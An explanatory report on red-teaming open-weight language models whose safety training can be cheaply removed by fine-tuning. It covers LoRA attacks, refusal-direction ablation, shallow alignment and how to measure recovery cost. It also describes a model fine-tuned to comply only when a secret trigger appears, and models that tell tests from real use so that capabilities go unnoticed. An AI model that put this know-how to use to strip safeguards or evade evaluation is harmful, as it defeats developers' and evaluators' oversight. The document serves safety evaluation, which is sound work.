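# Red-teaming AI models whose safety training can be removed by fine-tuning

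## Safety training, safety pretraining and what access to the weights allows

A red team is a group of testers who attack a system so that its makers learn of weaknesses before someone hostile exploits them. To test a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, they usually send it requests that it ought to refuse, word them in many ways, and count how often it complies. This method works better for a model that the public can reach only through the developer's website or programming interface than for a downloadable one, because anyone with a copy can train it further, which can remove the safe behaviour that the red team measured. How easily further training does this depends largely on when the developer added the safeguard while making the model.

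### From raw text to a hosted service

A language model consists mostly of its weights, a large set of numbers that determine how it responds to text. They start out as random values. In pretraining, the developer's software runs the model over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and has it predict each token from the ones before. After each batch, the software adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the correct tokens more probable. The model learns grammar, chemistry and French because they help it predict the text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, and that removing it afterwards is hard.

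Pretraining yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. It has no settled habit of refusing anything unless the developer has shaped its pretraining text. One way to do that is data filtering, which removes text on a dangerous subject so that the model does not learn it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. Safety pretraining targets behaviour instead, shaping the text so that the model learns safe conduct from the start rather than later as a correction.

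Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. The developer trains the base model on sample requests with good answers, so that it follows instructions, and then usually has it generate its own answers and rewards the better ones. Refusal training is part of this stage. Some of the sample requests are harmful, and the sample answers to those are refusals. Post-training also makes models more capable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with input from more than 100 experts, reports that improvements in capability increasingly come from work done after the initial training.

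A company that runs the model as a service then adds safeguards in software separate from the weights. Filters check requests and answers and block some of them, monitoring systems look for patterns of misuse, and account checks tie usage to a customer. Anthropic, for instance, screens queries to its models for hacking and biological-weapons risks and can close accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article. Developers layer these measures so that if one fails, another can still stop an attacker, which the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. In tests that the update reports, however, sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

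### Fine-tuning, capability and propensity

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The procedure is the same as before (predict, compare, adjust the weights), but shorter. Benign fine-tuning uses harmless data for an ordinary purpose, such as teaching a model a hospital's style of discharge letter, though it can weaken safety by accident. Adversarial fine-tuning uses the same procedure to remove safeguards or add harmful capability.

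Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, which once made fine-tuning impractical for most people. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs much less. A model's weights are stored in large matrices, or grids of numbers. LoRA leaves a matrix W unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so that the model computes with W + BA instead of W. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix holds a million weights. If B is 1,000 by 4 and A is 4 by 1,000, training adjusts only 8,000 numbers, less than one per cent of the original. The user can keep B and A in a small separate file or add their product to W permanently. LoRA is used for all kinds of ordinary customisation, but attackers can also use it to remove safety training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how researchers did this to Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model from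 2023, for under $200 of computing.

Some developers offer fine-tuning as a paid service without sharing the weights, and the same paper cites a case in which researchers used such a service to remove a closed model's safeguards. The developer of a closed model can at least inspect the training data and withdraw the fine-tuned model.

To describe what a fine-tuning attack changes, evaluators distinguish a model's capability, what it is able to do, from its propensity, what it tends to do when asked. Suppose a company trains a model to answer customers only in English, even when they write in French. The model's propensity to write French is close to zero, but its capability may be intact, since its pretraining data contained plenty of French. A short round of fine-tuning on French conversations would probably bring the language back. If the developer had instead filtered all French out of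 the pretraining data, the same fine-tuning would achieve little, because the model would first have to learn the language. Both models answer in English, so a tester who only writes to them and reads the replies could easily fail to tell them apart.

Refusal training, like the English-only rule, mostly changes propensity, and the knowledge behind a refused answer can stay in the weights. Data filtering is meant to lower capability itself.

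### What changes when someone holds the weights

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The standard definition of open source is stricter because it also requires an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided this account. An outside evaluator can therefore do anything to the weights of such a model but may still be unable to check what text it was trained on.

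*Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an overview by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides safeguards into model-based safeguards, which are part of the weights; scaffolding, which is separate software around the model; and procedural safeguards, such as rules on who gets access. Someone who downloads the raw weights receives only the model-based safeguards. A developer can publish a content filter with the model, and AISI thinks this is worthwhile against accidents and unskilled misusers, but the person running the model can leave the filter out because it is a separate program.

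Further training can remove the safeguards in a model's weights. Casper and colleagues say that an attacker with enough data and fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so a defence can at most make the work laborious. Much of an evaluator's job is therefore to estimate how much work an attacker would need to do, rather than to give a yes-or-no answer on whether the model is safe.

No one monitors a model that runs on a private computer, either. A hosted service keeps logs, and its operator can notice a customer who asks for malware forty times in an evening. Without such logs, the developer may never learn what people do with the model or how often.

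A developer also cannot recall a model's weights once it has released them. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published in August 2025 and which people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper appeared. A developer can slow the spread of an open-weight model by no longer offering the download, but it cannot patch the copies already made as it could a hosted model, so red teams need to run the demanding tests before release.

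Releasing a model's weights can still be worthwhile. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, lists what users gain: they can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a task, rely on a version that no provider can alter or retire, and do safety research that needs the weights. AISI does some of that research itself. But it argues that the same openness permanently removes the measures a closed developer would use to detect and respond to misuse.

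### Modified models in circulation

People use access to the weights to remove models' safeguards, and many share the results, mostly on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. In July 2026, Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models with tags meaning that someone had removed their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer.

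Tag searches miss models whose makers did not use the usual words, and wider searches have found more. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) searched the site by keyword and known producer for uploads between January 2024 and early March 2026, sorted the results with an AI classifier, and found 12,360 repositories connected with the removal of safeguards. Only 3,471 were original modified models. Another 8,164 were compressed copies, which run on ordinary consumer hardware, and the rest were training datasets and blends of models. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), had found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 on the site. The three totals count different things over different periods, so they do not show a trend. Better evidence of growth comes from the 10a Labs dataset alone, in which new originals rose from about 89 a month before a tool automated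 safeguard removal in late 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards.

The number of uploads is a poor measure of harm. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports an average of 15,461 downloads per model, but the tenth most popular model alone had about 2.6 million, so the typical figure must be far lower. 10a Labs also looked for software built on modified models and found 1,643 projects on GitHub. It classed a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning they could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes. The uploads do mean that an attacker need not fine-tune a model, because other people have already fine-tuned many popular models and posted the results.

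Taking the modified models down has limited effect. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a modified version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that the version's maker had advertised for offensive hacking. A month later, Stokel-Walker found other modified models from the same maker still on the site. According to 10a Labs, modified models persist because each original gives rise to an average of 2.4 compressed copies, under other accounts and on other sites, and these remain available after the original is removed.

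### How far open-weight models trail the closed ones

The loss of a downloadable model's safeguards matters more when the model is more capable, and the best downloadable models are now about three months behind the best closed models in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the leading open-weight model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the leader was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a lag of 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a stronger open model appears. Laboratories may also have had models at that level in private before they released any.

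Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at four months for the first part of 2026. Its running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an October 2025 estimate of about three months. So the gap has stayed in a narrow range for about a year while both open-weight and closed models improved.

The general figure can mislead about a particular danger. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability in October 2026, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI's tests in July had found a lag of four to seven months for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight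 model on cyber tasks at its release, but still significantly behind the strongest closed American models. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the strongest closed systems before similar abilities become available without the safeguards.

### Why questioning the released model is not enough

Conversation-based testing can also mislead testers about what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release as a result. A refusal doesn't show that a model lacks the ability. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks but went ahead after testers repeated the request a few times.

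Open weights also make testing harder because the model under test is only one of many that people can make from them. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 illustrate how much such models can differ. In August 2026 their developer, Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 as a model with "emergent cyber capabilities". According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai wrote that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. A thorough examination of GLM-5.2 in June would have described that model accurately but would not have shown how capable further training could make the same base model. Z.ai has far more computing power and skill than most people who download a model, so its result does not show what a lone attacker could do, which evaluators have to find out by experiment.

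A red team that only prompts the released model measures its propensity to comply with harmful requests while its refusal training is in place. The team cannot tell whether the refusals hide a capability that a few hours of fine-tuning would expose, or whether the model lacks the capability and an attacker would have to teach it. For open-weight releases, AISI therefore concludes that auditors need full access to the model and should measure its worst-case capabilities after adversarial fine-tuning.

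## How fine-tuning removes refusal training

Refusal training is easy to undo because it changes little in the model. It makes refusal the most likely reply to certain requests but leaves intact most of the knowledge the model would need to answer them. An attacker who fine-tunes the model only has to make refusal unlikely again.

### A shift in the odds

Suppose a model can begin its reply to a harmful question with either a refusal or an answer, and refusal training has raised the chance of a refusal to 99%. A language model computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds between those tokens. A 99% chance of refusal corresponds to a difference of about 4.6, and a 1% chance corresponds to about −4.6. Fine-tuning therefore has to shift the difference by about 9.2 to turn near-certain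 refusal into near-certain compliance, and it can do so without changing the factual information stored in the model.

Fine-tuning also makes its largest corrections at the start of the response. The correction to a token's score is proportional to one minus the probability the model gave that token. If a training example opens with an answer, and the model gave its first token a 1% probability, the correction is proportional to 0.99. Later tokens are easier to predict once an answer is under way, and a token the model gave a 90% probability gets a correction proportional to only 0.10.

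The numbers are only an illustration, because a real model chooses among many thousands of tokens and can phrase a refusal in many ways. But measurements on real models show a similar pattern.

### The first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models (7B means seven billion weights). For each token in a set of harmful answers, they measured how far the chat model's predictions differed from the base model's. The difference was large for the first few tokens and small after that, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

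The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Refusal training can bring the probability of the whole answer close to zero by lowering only the probability of the first token. In the extreme case, the probability of the rest stays at 1, and the model would finish any harmful answer if someone else supplied the first token.

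The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests. When the researchers made its replies begin with a stock refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording, so a few words were enough to make a model without refusal training look almost safe. When they started the chat model's replies with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time. With forty tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

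The usual training methods explain much of this. People who write sample refusals don't write ones that begin halfway through a harmful answer. In the later stage, the model generates its own replies and training rewards the better ones. If the model always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful continuation that training would penalize.

Shallow alignment also explains the speed of fine-tuning attacks. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which a model complies, rose from 1.5% before fine-tuning to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The first few tokens had the largest corrections, and the model's predictions for them changed the most.

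Refusal training can be extended beyond the first few tokens of a reply. The same team trained Llama 2 on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which reduced the success rate of the five-token attack from 42.1% to 2.8%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that changing the order of the training examples made the suppression of unsafe text 2.7 times stronger between the 20th and 100th tokens. The retrained Llama 2 lost less safety than the original when fine-tuned on harmless data, but it was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

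Qi and colleagues had more success restricting the fine-tuning itself, so that the model's predictions for the first few tokens of a response stayed close to the original model's. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples then raised the attack success rate to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the restriction. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could impose this restriction on its customers, but it would not protect an open-weight model, because attackers can choose their own training method.

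### The refusal direction

Other researchers looked for refusal in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Unlike the weights, activations change with every input. At each layer, the activations for one token form a list of up to several thousand numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these points for harmful requests and for harmless ones. They then tested what happened when they changed the activations along the direction from one average to the other.

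The experiment covered 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but with the direction erased, they mostly stopped refusing and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse ordinary requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga and answered that yoga could be dangerous.

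The change can be made permanent in the weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, this cost less than $5 of computing and required no further training or examples of harmful answers. How well it worked depended on the model and on the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the altered Qwen 72B complied with 78.0% with its default system prompt and 79.2% without it. The altered Llama 2 70B complied with 4.4% with Meta's safety-minded system prompt and 62.9% without it. Anyone running the raw weights can delete the system prompt, so the compliance rate without it is the relevant one for an open-weight release.

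The idea that a single direction controls refusal now looks too simple. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes later work in which Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a different direction for each, though with a shared core. Arditi and colleagues had warned that their direction might represent something like "danger" instead of refusal. Even so, removing that one direction stopped most refusals in most of the models they tested, so the later findings don't make the safeguard any harder to remove.

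The refusal direction and safety training's effect on the first few tokens of a reply may well be parts of one mechanism. Arditi and colleagues found the direction in the activations just after the user's request, where the model is about to choose the first token of its reply.

### The early fine-tuning experiments

The experiments that exposed the problem came before these explanations. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat, whose weights Meta had published, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could access only through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. To measure the result, they wrote HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories taken from the two companies' usage policies. The set is still in use. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the researchers calculated the share that scored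 5.

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a cost of less than $0.20, and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama 2. With 100 examples, the share reached 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama 2. The developers had used thousands or millions of examples in the safety training that this fine-tuning undid. OpenAI's checks on uploaded training data flagged none of the 100 examples. The researchers reported their results to OpenAI before publication, so the company may have changed its checks since.

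Better checks would not have solved the problem. The team also wrote ten examples that contained no harmful content but trained a model to put obedience first. Fine-tuning on these raised the share of harmful replies to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama 2. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to give harmful replies only when a request contained a secret trigger. That model gave harmful replies to 4.2% of the plain test requests and to 63.3% of the same requests with the trigger, so it would probably have passed an ordinary safety test.

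The team also tried data that a well-meaning customer might use, including Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. One pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama 2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly had a slightly smaller effect on both models. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected categories, so the average understates the loss of safety in them. Mixing refusal examples into the Alpaca data reduced the harm, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave harmful answers around 20% of the time.

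*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) showed that the largest Llama 2 model was no more resistant to losing its safety training than the small 7B model. The experiment, mentioned earlier, had a budget of under $200, which covered renting a single graphics processor (GPU) and generating the training data. Meta's version refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), while the fine-tuned version refused 5 (0.6%). The fine-tuned version also complied with most of a further 103 requests about copyright, a subject that the fine-tuning data did not cover, though it refused these more often than the rest.

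Lermen and colleagues tried a simple prompting trick on the original models, which still refused between 35% and 55% of the time. The fine-tuned 7B and 70B models refused nothing when given the same trick. Lermen and colleagues also point out that Meta's report on Llama 2 describes its safety training and red-teaming at length but doesn't discuss the possibility that somebody would fine-tune the model to misbehave. They kept their weights, dataset and exact methods private.

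*Badllama 3* (2024) estimates that removing safety training took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The paper's attack on Llama 3 70B took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. The attack produces a file of under 100 megabytes that anyone can add to their own copy of the model, so only one person has to run the attack.

### Accidental damage from harmless data

The Alpaca result was the odd one because the data included no instructions to help with crimes. Harmless fine-tuning might make a model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might make the model more compliant in general. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested both explanations on Llama 3 8B by comparing its activations before and after fine-tuning. Harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separable inside the fine-tuned model, but its activations had moved much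 further along a direction associated with compliance than along one associated with harmfulness.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They fine-tuned a safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 Alpaca examples and tracked the signals for refusal and compliance through its layers. The refusal signal was still there, but the compliance signal rose earlier and higher. Copying the original model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the original margin in favour of refusing.

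Refusals were as easy to restore as to remove. Ten refusal examples brought the attack success rate back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and fifty did so after fine-tuning on 5,000. In one version, starting each reply with an apology cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. Such small changes could hardly have restored the refusals if fine-tuning had erased what the model had learned about harmful requests. This is useful for a company that customises a model in good faith, provided that it retests the model afterwards.

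Some companies evidently don't check whether fine-tuning has made their models less safe, or don't repair the damage they find. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, compared two models fine-tuned for medicine with the Qwen3 models they came from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger. Fine-tuning for medicine doesn't always reduce safety, however. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that three families of medical models (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) were less safe than their originals, while a fourth, UltraMedical, was consistently safer.

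### Why models differ on the same data

Fine-tuning weakens refusals far more in some cases than in others. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. Zhang and colleagues used a different set of test requests from the other two teams, so the rows are comparable only within a study.

| Study | Model | Harmless training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
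| Qi and colleagues (2024) | Llama 2 7B | Summaries of chats | 1.5 | 23.4 |
| | Gemma 1.1 7B | The same | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 10,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 12.8 | 23.8 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | The same | 11.0 | 61.8 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | The same | 9.5 | 61.8 |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 100 Alpaca examples, all weights | 6.2 | 75.4 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 100 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 |
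| | Llama 3.1 8B | 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2 | 44.8 |

Some of the variation comes from the fine-tuning method, not the model. Guo and colleagues' three rows all cover the same model, but the results range from slightly safer than before to complying with three-quarters of harmful requests. LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, protected the model when there was little data, but gave much less protection when there was a lot. A tester who tried only the second of the three set-ups would have reported that harmless fine-tuning was safe.

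The choice of fine-tuning examples also matters. Zhang and colleagues scored each example in Dolly by how far it would push Llama 3 8B towards compliance. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples raised the attack success rate from 12.8% to 91.0%, while the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones reduced it to 2.0%. The damaging examples tended to be open questions with long answers, and tasks such as classification did little harm. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on the 100 Alpaca examples that an earlier theory had marked as least in conflict with safety, and attack success still rose above 50%.

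Neither point explains why Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, closely related models of the same size, differed so much after identical training. Zhang and colleagues report the difference but do not explain it. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. It argues that harmless data does damage when it contains requests the model would at first have refused, because training on the answers teaches the model to override its own refusals. Models refuse different things, so one dataset could contain many such requests for one model and few for another.

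One test of the idea used matched datasets with the same harmless answers, varying only how often Llama 3.1 8B initially refused the requests. As that rate rose from 6% to 18%, 49% and 88%, the average harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's replies to harmful requests rose from 1.07 to 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 on a five-point scale. A content filter flagged none of the examples in the main dataset, which was built on the same principle. The attack also required refusals that the model could not learn to get past by using a superficial cue. In two datasets with initial refusal rates of 94% and 91%, attack success after training was 5% where such a cue existed and 69% where it did not.

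This is good evidence that overridden refusals can cause damage, but they probably don't cause most of the damage from ordinary data. Wang and colleagues also tested 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had picked out as especially bad for safety, and Llama 3.1 8B had refused only 2% of them before fine-tuning. With unselected Alpaca examples and LoRA, its harmfulness score stayed at about 1, which agrees with Guo and colleagues' result for a small amount of data. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other explanations, including "elasticity", a tendency to move back towards the behaviour learned in pretraining, and how similar the new data is to the original safety data.

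The table also doesn't reliably rank the models, because the order can change with the amount of fine-tuning data. When Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 random Alpaca examples instead of 10,000, Llama 3 was the worst affected of their three models, at 36.8%, and the other two were at 26.3%. With the larger dataset, the order reversed. An evaluator has to run the test because they can't safely rely on results from a related model, or from the same model with a different amount of data.

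### Whether a model loses ability along with its refusals

Early attacks gave little evidence that removing a model's refusals also makes it less capable. Lermen and colleagues tested their fine-tuned model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. It scored 63% and 83%, each one point higher than Meta's original model.

Arditi and colleagues found much the same in more models. After its refusals were removed, Llama 3 70B went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B changed by more than chance would explain, and Yi's MMLU score fell by just 1.4 points. The exception was TruthfulQA, on which every altered model did worse, typically by one to three points. Its questions deal with conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that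 models learn to refuse, so this drop is not very surprising.

Guo and colleagues' results show that a model can lose many of its refusals without a heavy loss of ability, depending on how it is trained. After LoRA training on 5,000 harmless examples, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 44.8% of harmful requests, while its MMLU score fell only from 68.6% to 65.3%. Training all the weights on the same examples cut the score to 28.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and training them on just 100 examples cut it to 55.0%.

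Poorly done fine-tuning can make an attack look weaker than it is. When Qi and colleagues ran more passes over the Alpaca data in 2023, the share of harmful replies did not keep rising. They suspected that overtraining had made the models worse at answering harmful requests. An evaluator who sees refusals and exam scores fall together should suspect that the training run damaged the model's abilities before concluding that the model is harmless without its refusals.

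Exam scores are an imperfect measure of a model's abilities. Arditi and colleagues considered each of their coherence measures flawed in some way, and a multiple-choice exam does not test whether a model can complete a long, difficult task.

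## Deciding which safety claim and which attacker to test

A developer who calls an open-weight model safe could mean that it refuses harmful requests, that it lacks dangerous capabilities, that restoring those capabilities would take an attacker substantial resources, or that the release adds little to the risk from models people already have. Any of these can be true while the others are false, and they need different tests. An evaluator should find out which claim the developer is making, and about which attacker, before planning any training runs.

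### Four claims and the evidence for them

The claim that a model refuses harmful requests describes how the released version tends to behave. A low attack success rate on a large, varied set of harmful requests supports the claim, especially if the set includes jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. A reliable way to make the unmodified model comply refutes it. Fine-tuning results don't bear on this claim, because a fine-tuned copy is a different model. For example, Meta's Llama 2 70B refused most harmful requests, even though Lermen and colleagues could cheaply train it to comply.

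The claim that a model lacks a capability is harder to support. Refusals can hide a capability, so testers have to use a helpful-only version of the model, trained to comply with every request, or remove the refusals themselves. They then give it good prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Consistent failure supports the claim, and reliable success refutes it. The claim should also state which tools it covers, since a model with no knowledge of a subject may still answer well when given a textbook.

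Failure is becoming rarer as models improve. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, cites an admission Anthropic made in February 2026. After extensive testing of Claude Opus 4.6, the company could not confidently rule out that the model would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

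The third claim is that restoring a suppressed capability would take at least a stated amount of resources. Serious attacks support it if they all fail or need more than that amount, and a single attack that works with less refutes it. The claim does not follow from the absence of a capability. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with a single weight, a. The input x is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is x, and the model answers a·x. When a = 0, the model always answers 0, so its answers carry no information about the correct one. Its loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0. One update with a step size of 1 therefore moves a to 1, and every answer is correct. Real models are far more complicated, but they can also lack a capability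 and be close to acquiring it.

The last claim concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Studies of marginal risk are often called uplift studies, according to the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. Typically, some participants attempt a task with the model and others without it. Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with only an internet search. A difference that large would refute a claim that the release adds little risk compared with internet search, while a well-run study that found almost no difference would support it.

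Whether a release appears to add risk can depend on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several that developers might use: human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. A release could add a lot of risk compared with internet search but none compared with last month's best open-weight model. Even a model with no safeguards could pass if compared only with that open-weight model.

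Comparing each model with the latest alternatives also lets risk build up unnoticed. Suppose every release adds 5% to the existing risk. No single evaluation finds an increase above 5%, but after fifteen releases the risk has more than doubled. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) call this a "boiling frog" dynamic in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. A fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, would reveal the growth. However, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about whether they used a fixed or an updated baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that an open-weight release should never depend on a comparison with earlier open-weight releases, because nobody can withdraw the weights if the judgment is wrong.

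Companies may also know too little about each other's models and safeguards to compare them reliably. Williams and colleagues raise this doubt, and report that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred to comparisons with competitors. An evaluator can at least download and test a competitor's open-weight model. A closed model of equal ability is a poor baseline for an open release unless the comparison also accounts for the filters and account checks that make the closed model harder to misuse.

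### Defining recovery cost

A claim about recovery cost needs a capability threshold and a family of attacks. The family, F, specifies what attackers may change in the model, which data they have and which training methods they may use. For each attack a in F, let cost(a) be the training it takes and score(a) the model's score afterwards on a chosen test. For a threshold s, the recovery cost is

R(F, s) = min { cost(a) : a is in F and score(a) ≥ s }.

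The recovery cost for a family of attacks is the cost of the cheapest one that brings the model up to the threshold. If none does, the recovery cost for that family is infinite, though an attack outside the family might still succeed.

Rosati and colleagues use a similar definition. They count the weight updates an attack needs before the model's loss on the attacker's data falls to a set level, averaged over the randomness in training. They also distinguish a guarantee against one attack from a guarantee against a family of attacks, where the guarantee must hold for the fastest attack in the family.

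Counting fine-tuning updates makes experiments easier to compare but doesn't show how much an attack costs. An attacker may also spend money on data, failed runs and preparing the weights. But a model may resist thousands of updates and still take only minutes and tens of dollars to break, as Casper and colleagues point out. A developer who wants to claim that an attack is unaffordable should therefore convert the updates into money and time.

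The evaluator should set the threshold as carefully as the cost. If the threshold is too low, a trivial improvement counts as recovery, and if it is too high, a dangerous model can fall just short of it. The attacked model should also remain usable, so the evaluator can exclude attacks that destroy its general ability, as some of Guo and colleagues' training runs nearly did.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) distinguishes strong from weak resistance. Under strong resistance, no amount of fine-tuning takes the model past the harm threshold. Under weak resistance, fine-tuning eventually does, but only after more updates than the attacker's budget allows. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, which leaves weak resistance as the realistic goal for open-weight models. Calling a model "tamper-resistant" therefore means little without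 specifying how many updates, or how much attacker spending, it can resist.

### What failed and successful attacks show

Recovery cost is the cost of the cheapest successful attack in the family, so any successful attack gives an upper bound on it. If a developer claims a recovery cost of at least $10,000 and somebody reaches the threshold for $300, the claim is false, however many other attacks failed. A failed attack shows only that it didn't work with those settings and that budget. Adding more attacks to the family can lower the recovery cost but never raise it.

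Outside testers have often found defences less resistant to fine-tuning than claimed. Casper and colleagues report that papers on defences often describe models that withstand thousands or tens of thousands of adversarial fine-tuning examples, but that the best defences they knew of lasted only several hundred steps when separate teams attacked them. Developers may be testing their defences against the attacks they had in mind when designing them.

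A small change to an attack can greatly reduce the fine-tuning needed to restore a suppressed capability. Rosati and colleagues suppressed a capability in BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, and fine-tuning took 280 steps to restore it. After they rescaled some of the weights in a way that left the model's outputs unchanged, the same kind of fine-tuning took 25 steps. A tester who had run only the ordinary attack would have overestimated the number of steps needed elevenfold, and querying the two versions would not have revealed the difference. This was a single paired comparison on a tiny model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large ones.

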